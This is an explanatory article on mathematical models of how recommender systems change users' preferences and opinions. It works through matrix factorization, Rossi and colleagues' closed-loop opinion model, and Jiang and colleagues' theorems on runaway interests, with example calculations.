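# Mathematical models of how recommendations change people's preferences

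## What do models of preference change under recommendation describe?

A recommender system is software that selects, from a very large set of items, the few to show a particular person. Shops, video platforms, music services and social media feeds all use such systems. The system estimates what the person likes from their earlier reactions, such as ratings, purchases, clicks and minutes watched. Engineers have mostly designed recommenders as if people's tastes were fixed. But people also acquire tastes from what they watch and read, so recommendations may change a person's tastes, and with them the reactions the recommender learns from next.

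Since the late 2010s, researchers have written small mathematical models of how recommendations and preferences affect each other. These models represent a person with a few numbers. One rule determines how seeing an item changes the numbers, and another determines how the recommender picks the next item. The modeller applies both rules repeatedly, in a proof or a simulation, to see where the numbers end up.

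### People and items as vectors

The numbers in these models come from ordinary recommender engineering. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, described the approach behind their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. The ratings form a table with one row per person and one column per film, and most cells are empty because each person has rated only a few films. Matrix factorization estimates the empty cells. It gives every film a list of, say, 20 to 100 numbers, and every person a list of the same length. The film's list is its item vector, $q$, which measures how much the film has of each of a set of qualities. The person's list is the preference vector, $p$, which measures how much the person likes each quality, with negative numbers for dislike.

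The computer derives the qualities from the known ratings. It adjusts all the lists together until they reproduce those ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large numbers to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. Some of the resulting dimensions make sense to people. In the Netflix data, one ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads.

To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product, $p \cdot q$. The prediction also includes the average rating $\mu$, an adjustment $b_i$ for films that everyone rates high or low, and an adjustment $b_u$ for generous or harsh raters:

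$$\hat r = \mu + b_i + b_u + p \cdot q$$

In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, the film *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less. The predicted rating is therefore 3.9 stars before accounting for Joe's particular tastes. We can add two invented dimensions, the first running from serious (negative) to escapist (positive) and the second from quiet to spectacular. If Joe's preference vector is (0.8, −0.5) and the item vector of *Titanic* is (−0.5, 0.6), their inner product is 0.8 × (−0.5) + (−0.5) × 0.6 = −0.7, and the prediction falls to 3.2 stars. A light comedy with average ratings and item vector (0.9, −0.4) has an inner product of 0.92 with Joe's vector, which gives a prediction of 3.4 + 0.92 = 4.32 stars, so the recommender shows Joe the comedy.

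Models of preference change usually drop the averages and keep the inner product. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, call this product a person's affinity for an item. They also give every vector length one, so affinity lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

Large systems still compute inner products, but rarely as the last step. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes the common industrial arrangement, in which a fast retrieval stage finds candidates and a separate stage ranks them. Retrieval often uses an inner product between one vector for the buyer and one for the product. Shopify's newer system uses a language model to generate short product codes directly from the buyer's history. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code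 drops* (2026), the For You feed on X finds posts from unfamiliar accounts by comparing vectors, then ranks all candidates by the predicted probabilities of 15 actions, including liking, replying, muting and reporting. A single affinity number is therefore a reasonable model of retrieval but only a crude model of ranking.

### The four parts and the loop

Every model of this family has four parts.

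- The person's state at step $t$ is usually the preference vector $p_t$, or a single number if the model has only one issue.
- The policy is the recommender's rule for choosing the next item $q_t$ from what it has recorded so far. It may always take the item with the highest estimated affinity, or mix in some exploration, meaning items that it shows at random or in order to learn.
- The feedback $y_t$ is whatever the recommender gets to record: a rating, a click, a purchase. It depends on the person's state but seldom reveals all of it.
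- The update rule turns $p_t$ into $p_{t+1}$, given the item and perhaps the person's reaction to it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulate a user whose interest in an item is a number $\mu$ and who clicks on it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click raises the interest by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. If a user's interest in cycling videos is 0.5 and the step is 0.1, a size chosen here for legibility, the user clicks with probability 0.62. A click raises the interest to 0.6 and the probability of the next click to 0.65, while ignoring the video lowers them to 0.4 and 0.60. After a click, the recommender also raises its estimate of the user's interest in cycling, which makes it more likely to show another cycling video.

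Much of the literature uses the phrase "feedback loop" for either of two processes that run at once in these models. In the first, the recommender learns from reactions to items that it selected itself. This happens in any system with regular retraining, even if nobody's preferences change. In the second, recommendations change the person's preferences, which happens only if the update rule changes $p_t$. In a full closed loop, recommendations change the person, and the person's reactions change the recommendations.

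The standard assumption is that a person's preferences stay fixed, so $p_{t+1} = p_t$. Engineers have long known that this is false. Koren and colleagues let the preference vector vary with time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later, and this improved their predictions. But in their model, preferences change over time regardless of what the system recommends. Models of preference change make that change depend on the recommendations, so the designer's choice of what to recommend today also shapes future preferences.

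Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that the usual measures of success don't detect changes in users' preferences. A system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would score well as long as the person stayed engaged. Tastes also change without a recommender, so judging its influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues propose using the preference changes that would occur under random recommendations as the baseline, since this approximates having no recommender.

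### True preferences, estimated preferences and behaviour

Three quantities are easy to confuse. True preferences, $p_t$, are the person's actual tastes. Estimated preferences, $\hat p_t$, are the recommender's current guess at those tastes. Observed behaviour, meaning the person's clicks and purchases, is the only one of the three that is recorded.

A recommender system's estimates of people's tastes can become wrong even when the tastes don't change. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a toy example with two viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system shows both a drama first. Both rate it highly, so the system shows them more dramas, collects more high ratings, and estimates that they have the same taste. If it had shown both of them even one science fiction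 film at random, their ratings would have revealed the difference.

Behaviour can also shift without any change in taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences, adding ten new items every round. Under several common recommendation algorithms, the users' choices grew more alike, and more so when the algorithm retrained every round than when it trained once, but the users got no matching gain in satisfaction. So when people on real platforms increasingly consume the same things, their tastes have not necessarily become more alike.

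If someone clicked on five cycling videos last month and none this month, there are three possible explanations. She may have lost interest. The system may have lowered its estimate of her interest and stopped offering her cycling videos. Or her tastes and the videos offered may be unchanged, and she clicked on none because they sat lower on the page or because she was busy. Position alone can change which item a user picks. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, a user picks the item with the largest product of appeal and a position weight, which is 1 for first place and about 0.57 for second. An item with appeal 0.5 in first place (score 0.50) therefore beats one with appeal 0.8 in second place (score 0.46). If the two swap places, the item with appeal 0.8 wins easily.

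Data that would separate the explanations are rare. *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling* (2023) examined a dataset with both ratings and separate labels of true preference. A large proportion of the low-rated items were labeled "like", and some of the highly rated items had the opposite label. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) tried to compute what ratings would have been without a recommender, using ratings that the recommender had already influenced. Every such method needs assumptions about how the recommender influences ratings, and Jiang and colleagues list the fact that interests can't be observed among the main limits of their own analysis.

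### Extremity, polarization and narrowing

In these models, extreme preferences, polarization and being trapped in a bubble are separate outcomes, and one can occur without the others, though public debate tends to treat them as one complaint.

Extremity is how far a person's preferences have moved towards the end of the scale, or how strong they have become. Polarization is the division of a population into two opposed groups. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case in which everyone holds the same extreme view, so extremity is at its maximum and polarization at its minimum. The table works this out for 100 people on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as the neutral point. It measures polarization by one of the review's indices, the standard deviation divided by its largest possible value. This index is 0 when everyone agrees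 and 1 when two equal groups are at opposite ends of the scale.

| Opinions of 100 people | Average distance from neutral | Polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All at 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 at 4, 50 at 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50 at 0, 50 at 10 | 5 | 1 |

The psychological term "group polarization" adds to the confusion, because it refers to all members of a discussion group moving towards the same extreme. In the table, this is a move from the first row towards the second.

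The changes a model can describe also depend on the scale it uses for preferences. Jiang and colleagues let an interest be any real number, so it can grow without limit. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the preference vector always has length one, so it can turn towards an item but never become stronger overall.

Narrowing is a loss of variety, either in what the system shows or in what the person likes. Starnini and colleagues borrow a convenient measure from political science to count opinions, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the share of category $i$. A feed split equally among four genres scores 4, while a feed with 85% of one genre and 5% of each of the other three scores about 1.4. The two viewers in Krauth and colleagues' example see a narrower range of content, but their tastes are as broad as before and neither has become extreme.

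Jiang and colleagues use "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure to an item or category reinforces a person's liking or dislike of it, and "filter bubble" only for the recommender's selection of limited content. Either can occur without the other. Someone might replay one album until nothing else appeals, with no recommender involved, and a recommender might show a narrow range of content to someone whose tastes never change. To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues model a single item shown forever, so the recommender has no choices to make. In opinion dynamics, "echo chamber" usually has a social meaning instead. Starnini and colleagues measure it by the correlation between a person's opinion and the average opinion of the people who influence that person.

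### Fixed points, convergence and regret

A fixed point is a state that the loop leaves unchanged. If a single opinion $x$ follows the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.2$, the fixed point is 0.4, because the rule maps 0.4 to itself. An opinion that starts at 1 moves to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and converges to 0.4. This fixed point is stable because the opinion returns to it after any disturbance. The rule $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t - 0.2$ has the same fixed point, but there it is unstable. An opinion that starts at 0.5 moves up to 0.55, 0.625 and 0.74, and one that starts at 0.3 moves down by the same amounts. Both are cases of the linear rule $x_{t+1} = (1+k)\,x_t + b$, which Jiang and colleagues solve in full. The interest converges when $k$ is between −2 and 0, and moves away from the fixed point exponentially when $k$ is above 0, unless it starts exactly there.

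Regret measures a recommender's performance as the difference between the best attainable reward and the reward it obtained, summed over all rounds. It depends on how reward is defined. Dean and Morgenstern define reward either as the affinity $p_t \cdot q_t$ or as the closeness of the person's present preferences to the original ones, $p_t \cdot p_0$. Each has a maximum of 1. Suppose a person starts at (1, 0) and, after many showings of an item at (0.6, 0.8), has moved all the way to the item. If the recommender keeps showing that item, affinity stays at 1 and the first kind of regret stops growing. Closeness to the start stays at 0.6, so the second kind grows by 0.4 in every further round.

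### Where the models come from

Models of preference change under recommendation draw on three fields. Opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how views change in groups, contributed the update rules. In its early models, by French in the 1950s and later by Abelson and by DeGroot, people move towards the opinions of others. Later models added other mechanisms, such as biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they reject.

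Models based on control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to an input, treat the recommendation as that input. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models a person's opinion on a topic as pulled by other people, the person's initial opinion, their views on related topics, and the stance that the recommender presents. The recommender's pull is proportional to the gap between its stance and the person's current opinion, so a perfectly matching recommendation exerts none. Under Jiang and colleagues' click rule, by contrast, a well-matched item is likely to get a click and strengthen the interest further. The two models make different assumptions about whether agreeable content merely confirms a taste or intensifies it, so the same feed leads to different outcomes in each.

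Recommender algorithms came from machine learning and range from matrix factorization to bandit algorithms, which choose among options while still learning how good each one is. For a long time, recommender researchers simulated users whose views did not change, while opinion researchers modelled people without a recommender. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), Rossi and colleagues proposed one of the first frameworks to combine the two approaches in 2021. It has one user with an opinion on one topic and a simple recommender that chooses at every step between two articles from opposite extremes.

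## What happens to one person's opinion when the recommender learns from their clicks?

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019 manuscript, published 2021) models a person who reads about one contested issue, such as immigration, on a site that collects news from many outlets. The model has one user and two kinds of article, and is small enough to solve by hand.

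### The rules

The person's state is a single opinion $x_t$ between −1 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favour). At each step the site shows one article, whose position $q_t$ is either −1 or +1. The opinion then changes by the update rule

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_t + \gamma q_t, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

$x_0$ is the person's starting opinion, which Rossi and colleagues call the prejudice. It represents beliefs from earlier experience or from people the person trusts, and it influences the person's opinion at every step. The three nonnegative weights measure the influence of the prejudice, the current opinion and the new article.

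The person also decides whether to click. The probability of a click is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, x_t q_t$$

so someone with an opinion of 0.30 clicks on 65% of articles in favour and 35% of articles against. This preference for agreeable content is a confirmation bias. The opinion moves by the same amount whether or not the person clicks, because the model assumes that the headline alone is enough to influence them.

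The recommender cannot observe the person's opinion, so it counts how often it has shown each position and how often the person clicked on it. It first shows each position once, in random order. After that, it shows the position with the higher click rate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon$. If the rates are equal, it shows either position with equal probability. Rossi and colleagues mostly set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, so about one article in twenty comes from the position with the lower click rate.

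### Two places where the opinion can settle

Suppose the +1 articles have the higher click rate and keep it. The average position of the articles shown is then $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, and the average opinion $m_t$ follows

$$m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + \alpha x_0 + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)$$

This is a linear rule of the kind that appeared in the previous section, and because $\beta$ is below 1 its fixed point is stable. Setting $m_{t+1} = m_t$ and using $1-\beta = \alpha+\gamma$ gives the long-run average $m_+$. If the −1 articles keep the lead instead, only the sign of the article term changes:

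$$m_+ = \frac{\alpha x_0 + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}, \qquad m_- = \frac{\alpha x_0 - \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

The click rates follow from the click rule. With +1 in the lead, the person sees a +1 article with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and clicks on it with probability $(1+m_+)/2$, and sees a −1 article with probability $\varepsilon$ and clicks with probability $(1-m_+)/2$. Adding the two cases, and doing the same for the other lead, gives

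$$c_+ = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)\,m_+, \qquad c_- = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)\,m_-$$

The main example in the paper has $\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.70$, $\gamma = 0.15$, a prejudice of 0.30 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With the same starting view and recommender, this person can end up moderately in favour or mildly against, depending on whether +1 or −1 leads. If +1 leads, the average opinion settles at (0.045 + 0.135)/0.30 = 0.60, and the person clicks on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.60 = 77% of articles. If −1 leads, it settles at (0.045 − 0.135)/0.30 = −0.30, with a click rate of 63.5%.

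If the site picks articles by coin toss ($\varepsilon = 0.5$), both formulas give an opinion of 0.15 and a click rate of 50%. Random articles average out to neutral, so they halve this person's initial leaning.

The opinion keeps fluctuating instead of settling at 0.60. It approaches 0.65 during an unbroken run of +1 articles. A single −1 article then lowers it to 0.35, and it climbs back through 0.44 and 0.50.

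On the upper branch, where +1 leads, anyone whose prejudice lies between 0 and $1-2\varepsilon$ ends with a more extreme opinion than they began with, whatever the weights. In the example, this range runs from neutral to 0.90. On the lower branch, our reader moves from 0.30 to −0.30, so their opinion changes a lot but becomes no more extreme. Across many simulations with other weights and prejudices, Rossi and colleagues found that most paths ended further from neutral than they started. They call this polarization, but because the model has only one person, it is extremity.

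### How early clicks choose the branch

The first two articles already considerably affect what the recommender shows next. By the rules above, for the person with prejudice 0.30, +1 then leads 41% of the time, −1 leads 13% of the time, and the two are tied the remaining 46%. Allowing for the coin toss and exploration, the third article is a −1 article about three times in eight, even though this person leans toward +1.

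If −1 has taken the lead, two more −1 articles bring the opinion below zero, whichever order the first two articles came in. From then on the person actually prefers −1 articles, and the click record supports the recommender's choice. In the long run, the difference between the two click rates equals the size of the average opinion. The rates are 80% and 20% on the upper branch, and 65% and 35% on the lower one.

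Exploration doesn't get the recommender out of the branch with fewer clicks. A +1 article shown to someone at −0.30 gets a click 35% of the time, which correctly measures how the person reacts now. But the recommender can't learn from this that the rate would reach 77% if it showed +1 articles for long enough to change the person's opinion. In a 2022 talk on the model, Rossi and colleagues described this in terms of the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The person is like a slot machine with two arms whose payouts depend on which arms the recommender has pulled before.

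A branch can last only if the opinion it produces keeps generating the clicks that sustain it. The upper branch needs $m_+ > 0$ and the lower needs $m_- < 0$, so both are possible when

$$-\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(1-2\varepsilon) \;<\; x_0 \;<\; \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(1-2\varepsilon)$$

In the example, $\gamma$ equals $\alpha$ and the limits are −0.90 and 0.90, so nearly everyone could end up on either side. With $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.10$, the prejudice weighs twice as much as the article, and the limits shrink to ±0.45. A person who starts at 0.60 then always ends on the same side. Simulations by Rossi and colleagues, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each prejudice, matched these limits closely.

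The derivation assumes that the same position stays in the lead from the third step onwards, but the lead can switch. One path simulated by Rossi and colleagues begins with mostly −1 articles and ends with mostly +1. The lead switches less often as the counts grow, because each new click then changes the click rates less, and the simulated averages cluster around the two formulas. But the 2022 talk still listed justifying the assumption as an open problem.

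The split is also the reason to compute two averages instead of one. If a large group of identical readers divided evenly between the two branches in the example, their mean opinion would be (0.60 − 0.30)/2 = 0.15, the same as under random recommendation, although no reader would hold that view for long. A survey that reported only the mean would show no effect from personalization.

### What the extra clicks cost

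Random recommendation serves as the baseline here, as it does for Carroll and colleagues. Rossi and colleagues define the opinion distortion $D$ as the long-run opinion minus its value under random recommendation, and the click gain $G$ as the matching difference in click rate. From the formulas above,

$$D = \pm\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}(1-2\varepsilon), \qquad G = \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)\left(\pm\frac{\alpha x_0}{\alpha+\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}(1-2\varepsilon)\right)$$

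with plus signs on the upper branch and minus signs on the lower. In the example the distortion is 0.45 in either direction, and the gain is 27 percentage points on the upper branch and 13.5 on the lower.

The first term in the gain comes from matching articles to the opinion the person would have held under random recommendation, which is 0.15. On the upper branch, this matching adds 6.75 points, and the other 20.25 points come from the change in opinion that the recommendations caused. On the lower branch, the matching term is negative because the site mostly shows articles the person would have liked less at 0.15, so the whole gain depends on changing their opinion. The recommender has no information about opinions and no instruction to change them, but it counts clicks, and in this model people click more after their opinion has changed.

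Eliminating $\varepsilon$ from the two formulas leaves a direct relation between gain and distortion:

$$G = \frac{\alpha}{2\gamma}\,x_0 D + \frac{\alpha+\gamma}{2\gamma}\,D^2$$

This curve depends only on the person's weights and prejudice. Changing $\varepsilon$ moves the outcome along the curve, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ gives the same clicks with less distortion. For a person with zero prejudice, the first term is zero, and halving the distortion removes three quarters of the gain.

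The table gives the long-run values for the example as $\varepsilon$ rises.

| $\varepsilon$ | Opinion if +1 leads | Click rate | Opinion if −1 leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 81% | −0.34 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 72% | −0.25 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

Raising the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.10 on the upper branch reduces the distortion by 11% and the click gain by 19%, so a site that cares only about clicks has good reason to keep $\varepsilon$ low. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.35 also benefits the reader, because the condition for the lower branch then fails and the recommender can no longer hold them on the side opposite to their starting view.

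### Which assumptions produce the result

Opinions become extreme mainly because every article in the model sits at one end of the scale or the other, so repeatedly reading articles from one end pulls a person's opinion towards it. Rossi and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to news outlets that slant their coverage to suit partisan audiences.

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) keeps the update rule but allows articles to stand anywhere on the scale. The recommender receives a larger reward the closer an article is to the person's opinion. It repeats whichever past article earned the most and tries a new random one at fixed intervals. If it never tries a new one, the opinion converges to a weighted average of the prejudice and the first article, with equal weights in our example. A reader who starts at 0.30 ends at 0.40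 if the first article is at 0.50, and at 0.20 if it is at 0.10. Whether the opinion becomes more extreme then depends on the supply of articles. One simulation gave 5,000 users initial opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2 and drew articles from a bell curve around 0. Most users ended with lower opinions than they started with.

Exploration also works differently on a continuous scale. If the random articles are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that a new one beats the current one generally equals the distance between the current article and the person's opinion. An article 0.4 away is replaced in 40% of trials, and one 0.05 away in only 5%. The system therefore tends towards articles that match the person's opinion, and these barely change it. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* reports similar simulation results, in which opinions changed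 little when many stances were available. When there were few, offering neutral content reduced extremity.

Because the weights add up to one, the opinion can never leave the scale, and the prejudice keeps it well short of the ends. Without the pull of the prejudice ($\alpha = 0$), every reader in the example would settle near 0.90 or −0.90 regardless of where they began, and the click rate would be 90.5%. Jiang and colleagues' model has no such pull, and interest can grow without limit.

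The end points depend only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\gamma$. Dividing both by 100, and raising $\beta$ to make up the difference, gives the same two opinions, reached a hundred times more slowly. Which of the two the reader reaches would presumably change, since the recommender would have time to learn the reader's original leaning before altering it. In the example, a single headline moves the reader from 0.30 to 0.405, which seems like a lot, so the example may exaggerate the role of early luck.

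The model also assumes that headlines influence people who don't click, which has some support. In *Headlines win elections*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) ran four preregistered online experiments in which participants browsed newspaper pages that mentioned invented politicians. In a mock election afterwards, participants preferred the names that had appeared more often, except when the news about them was clearly negative. This is evidence that people can be influenced without deliberate reading, but the effect was on liking for a name, not on opinion about an issue. More people report scrolling through headlines than reading the stories, according to Feezell, Searles and colleagues (2025) in *Scrolling headlines and clicking stories*. The model gives every article the same $\gamma$, although some headlines are more persuasive than others. MIT Sloan describes work by Allen and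 coauthors, who combined survey responses with language-processing tools to predict the persuasive effect of each vaccine headline that more than 100 people saw on Facebook early in the vaccine rollout.

Rossi and colleagues call their assumption conservative. If people were influenced only by what they read, they argue, the bias in their opinions could only be stronger, since they would read mostly what they agree with. A later model makes it possible to check this. In the version by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, an article affects the opinion only after a click, and otherwise the opinion drifts back towards the prejudice:

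$$x_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha x_0 + \beta x_t}{\alpha+\beta} \quad \text{(no click)}$$

If this update uses the click rule of Rossi and colleagues, with the weights of the example, the average opinion under random recommendation stays at 0.30 instead of falling to 0.15. People who read selectively therefore do keep a stronger bias, as the argument predicts, but the recommender adds less to that bias. The upper branch settles near 0.58, which is 0.28 above the new baseline, compared with a distortion of 0.45 in the original model. The lower branch rises from −0.30 to about −0.1, because the reader skips many of the −1 articles that would have changed their mind. Personalization still makes a mild supporter more extreme when only clicked articles count, but its ability to turn that supporter into an opponent depends heavily on unread headlines also affecting opinion.

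If content influences only people who click on it, a person can resist by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider someone with an initial opinion of −1 who is shown only content at +1. With their weights ($\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.2$), a person who always clicks ends up at 0.375, on the other side of the issue. A person who gradually stops clicking returns to −1 but no longer gets any use out of the site. Under a third policy, the person clicks less only when their opinion has drifted more than 0.1 from where it started. This kept the opinion within that distance at the end of each period and left the person better off than either alternative, by a measure that weights enjoyment and drift equally. However, the third policy requires people to notice how far their own views have moved.

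In the original model, confirmation bias affects only what the person clicks on. Their opinion updates the same way whether or not they agree with an article, so any lasting imbalance in what they see must come from the recommender. Once one position has a higher click rate, the person's biased clicks help keep it ahead. If they instead clicked on half of all articles regardless of position, both click rates would tend to 50%, and the position with the higher rate would change by chance.

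Real clicks depend on more than whether a reader agrees with an article. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports an experiment that randomized the rank of political articles and the number of likes shown beside them. Moving an article from the bottom of the list to the top raised its predicted click probability by 141–162%. Articles with the lowest like counts received 7.2% of clicks, against 21% for those with the highest, and like counts alone predicted clicks better than either political stance or rank. In the example, a +1 article is initially 86% more likely to get a click than a −1 article. If rank and likes were unrelated to the position an article takes, they would make clicks a noisier signal for the recommender. If the site also put articles with the leading position at the top, the extra clicks would strengthen that position's lead.

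A recommender that counts only clicks also misses some agreement, because people share links without clicking on them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that about 75% of the links were shared without a click, more often when the content was extreme or matched the user's politics.

Testing the whole model would require tracking, over the same period, what a site showed each person, what they clicked and how their opinion changed. Rossi and colleagues noted in 2022 that good data of this kind were scarce, and that real users and platforms are much more complex than the model. The values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the example are illustrative and were not measured from readers.

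## When do a person's interests keep growing more extreme?

Unlike Rossi and colleagues' model, Jiang and colleagues' click rule has nothing that pulls a person's interests back towards where they began. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, interest in an item eventually exceeds any limit. Kalimeris and colleagues later proved a related result for matrix factorization. Both results depend on the definition of runaway interest and on the assumptions about how people change.

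### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues put a person's interests in all items into one list of numbers, $\mu_t$, and measure how far the list has moved from its start by the distance $\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty$$

This means the distance exceeds any given bound at some time, though it may shrink again afterwards. The interests are strongly degenerate if the ordinary limit is infinite, so that the distance eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

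The theorems concern one item that the person sees repeatedly. Each time, the person's interest in it changes by a random amount that may depend on how interested they already are.

Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be a level at or above which an interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. A continuity condition ensures that these chances do not shrink to zero at any finite level.

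The click rule from the first section, with steps of 0.1, shows how the proof works. Suppose the interest lies between −1 and 1. If it is at 0 or above, 11 clicks in a row take it past 1, and each click has probability at least one half. If it is below 0, 11 ignored showings in a row take it past −1, and each showing is ignored with probability at least one half. So in every block of 11 showings, the interest has at least a 1 in 2,048 chance of leaving the range. The probability that it stays inside for $k$ blocks is at most $(1 - 1/2048)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. The same argument works for a range of any width.

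Theorem 2 gives strong degeneracy under two additional conditions. The steps must have a maximum size, and far from zero the average step must point outward by at least some fixed amount. Under the click rule with step $\delta$, the average change is $\delta(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of a click. With $\delta = 0.1$ this is 0.024 at an interest of 0.5 and 0.076 at an interest of 2. Over many showings the outward push adds up, while the random deviations average out. An interest that has gone far enough therefore has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, it moves far out again by Theorem 1, and eventually it leaves and does not return.

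Chance partly decides whether the interest ends in ever stronger liking or ever stronger dislike. Under the click rule, the standard gambler's-ruin calculation shows that an interest starting at $x$ grows upward with probability very nearly $\Phi(x/\sqrt{\delta})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With steps of $\delta = 0.1$, an interest that starts at 0.5 grows in 94% of cases and turns into dislike in the other 6%. The starting interest matters more when each showing changes it less. An interest that starts at 0.1 grows in 62% of cases with steps of 0.1 and in 84% with steps of 0.01.

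### Processes that meet the weak definition without running away

Many harmless processes are weakly degenerate. Suppose a coin toss moves the interest up or down by 0.01, regardless of what the person likes. The conditions of Theorem 1 hold because the interest can always rise and always fall. This random walk has no tendency in either direction and returns to its starting point infinitely often. After 5,000 tosses it is typically about 0.7 from its start, whereas an interest that rose by 0.01 each time would have moved by 50.

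Even an interest that keeps returning to its average can count as degenerate. Suppose that at every step it moves halfway back to its average and then receives a random shock from a normal distribution. Large shocks are rare but have no upper limit, so given enough time the interest exceeds any bound. By a result in *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013), the highest value among $n$ steps of such a process grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations. By a sharper formula of Berman's, which *Moments of Maximum* (2019) applies to processes of this kind, the typical record is about 5 standard deviations after a million steps and about 6 after a billion. This growth is too slow to describe the person's taste as running away. If the shocks have a maximum size, the interest stays within fixed limits and is not degenerate.

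Jiang and colleagues state that, by Theorem 2, the interest in every item in their simulation goes to plus or minus infinity, but the theorem does not apply to about half of the items. They draw the step $\delta$ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the steps are negative. With a negative step, a click lowers the interest and ignoring the item raises it, as with a song that someone tires of. The average change is then always towards zero, and interest in the item is only weakly degenerate. With a step of −0.01, it usually stays within 0.2 of zero and would take on the order of $10^{23}$ showings to reach 1.

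Only strong degeneracy therefore describes runaway interest, and it requires an outward push that persists however strong the interest already is.

### What the recommender can change

With a fixed set of items and strongly degenerate interests, the recommender mainly affects how fast interests change. Jiang and colleagues simulated a person with initial interests between −1 and 1 who sees 5 items per step from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared how fast interests changed under five recommenders, and then let the pool grow over 10,000 steps.

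| Recommender | How it chooses | Do interests stop drifting in a growing pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Has access to the step sizes $\delta$ and shows the items with the largest | No |
| Oracle | Has access to the true interests and shows the highest | No |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record and shows the highest draws | Only if the pool grows in proportion to time |
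| UCB | Adds a bonus for uncertainty to each click rate, and shows every new item first | Nearly, even if the pool grows more slowly than that |
| Random | Picks items at random | Yes, even if the pool grows more slowly than that |

Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. The paper's long-run formulas suggest speeds of about 0.021 per step for the Optimal Oracle and, counting only items with a positive step, about 0.002 for random recommendation.

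An accurate recommender makes a person's interests grow extreme faster because it keeps showing items the person already likes, and each click strengthens the liking. Jiang and colleagues say that the Optimal Oracle maximizes both long-term clicks and the speed of change. Under their click rule, the claim about clicks can't hold for the whole pool of items. About half of the items with the largest steps in interest start with a negative interest, which sinks further until the person ignores them. The ordinary Oracle should therefore collect more clicks in the long run.

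Exploring a little, by adding random noise to the Oracle's scores, made interests change faster because the Oracle found items with larger steps than those it had started with. Beyond that, more noise steadily slowed the change. But even random recommendation leads to runaway interests if the pool of items is fixed, because every item keeps being recommended.

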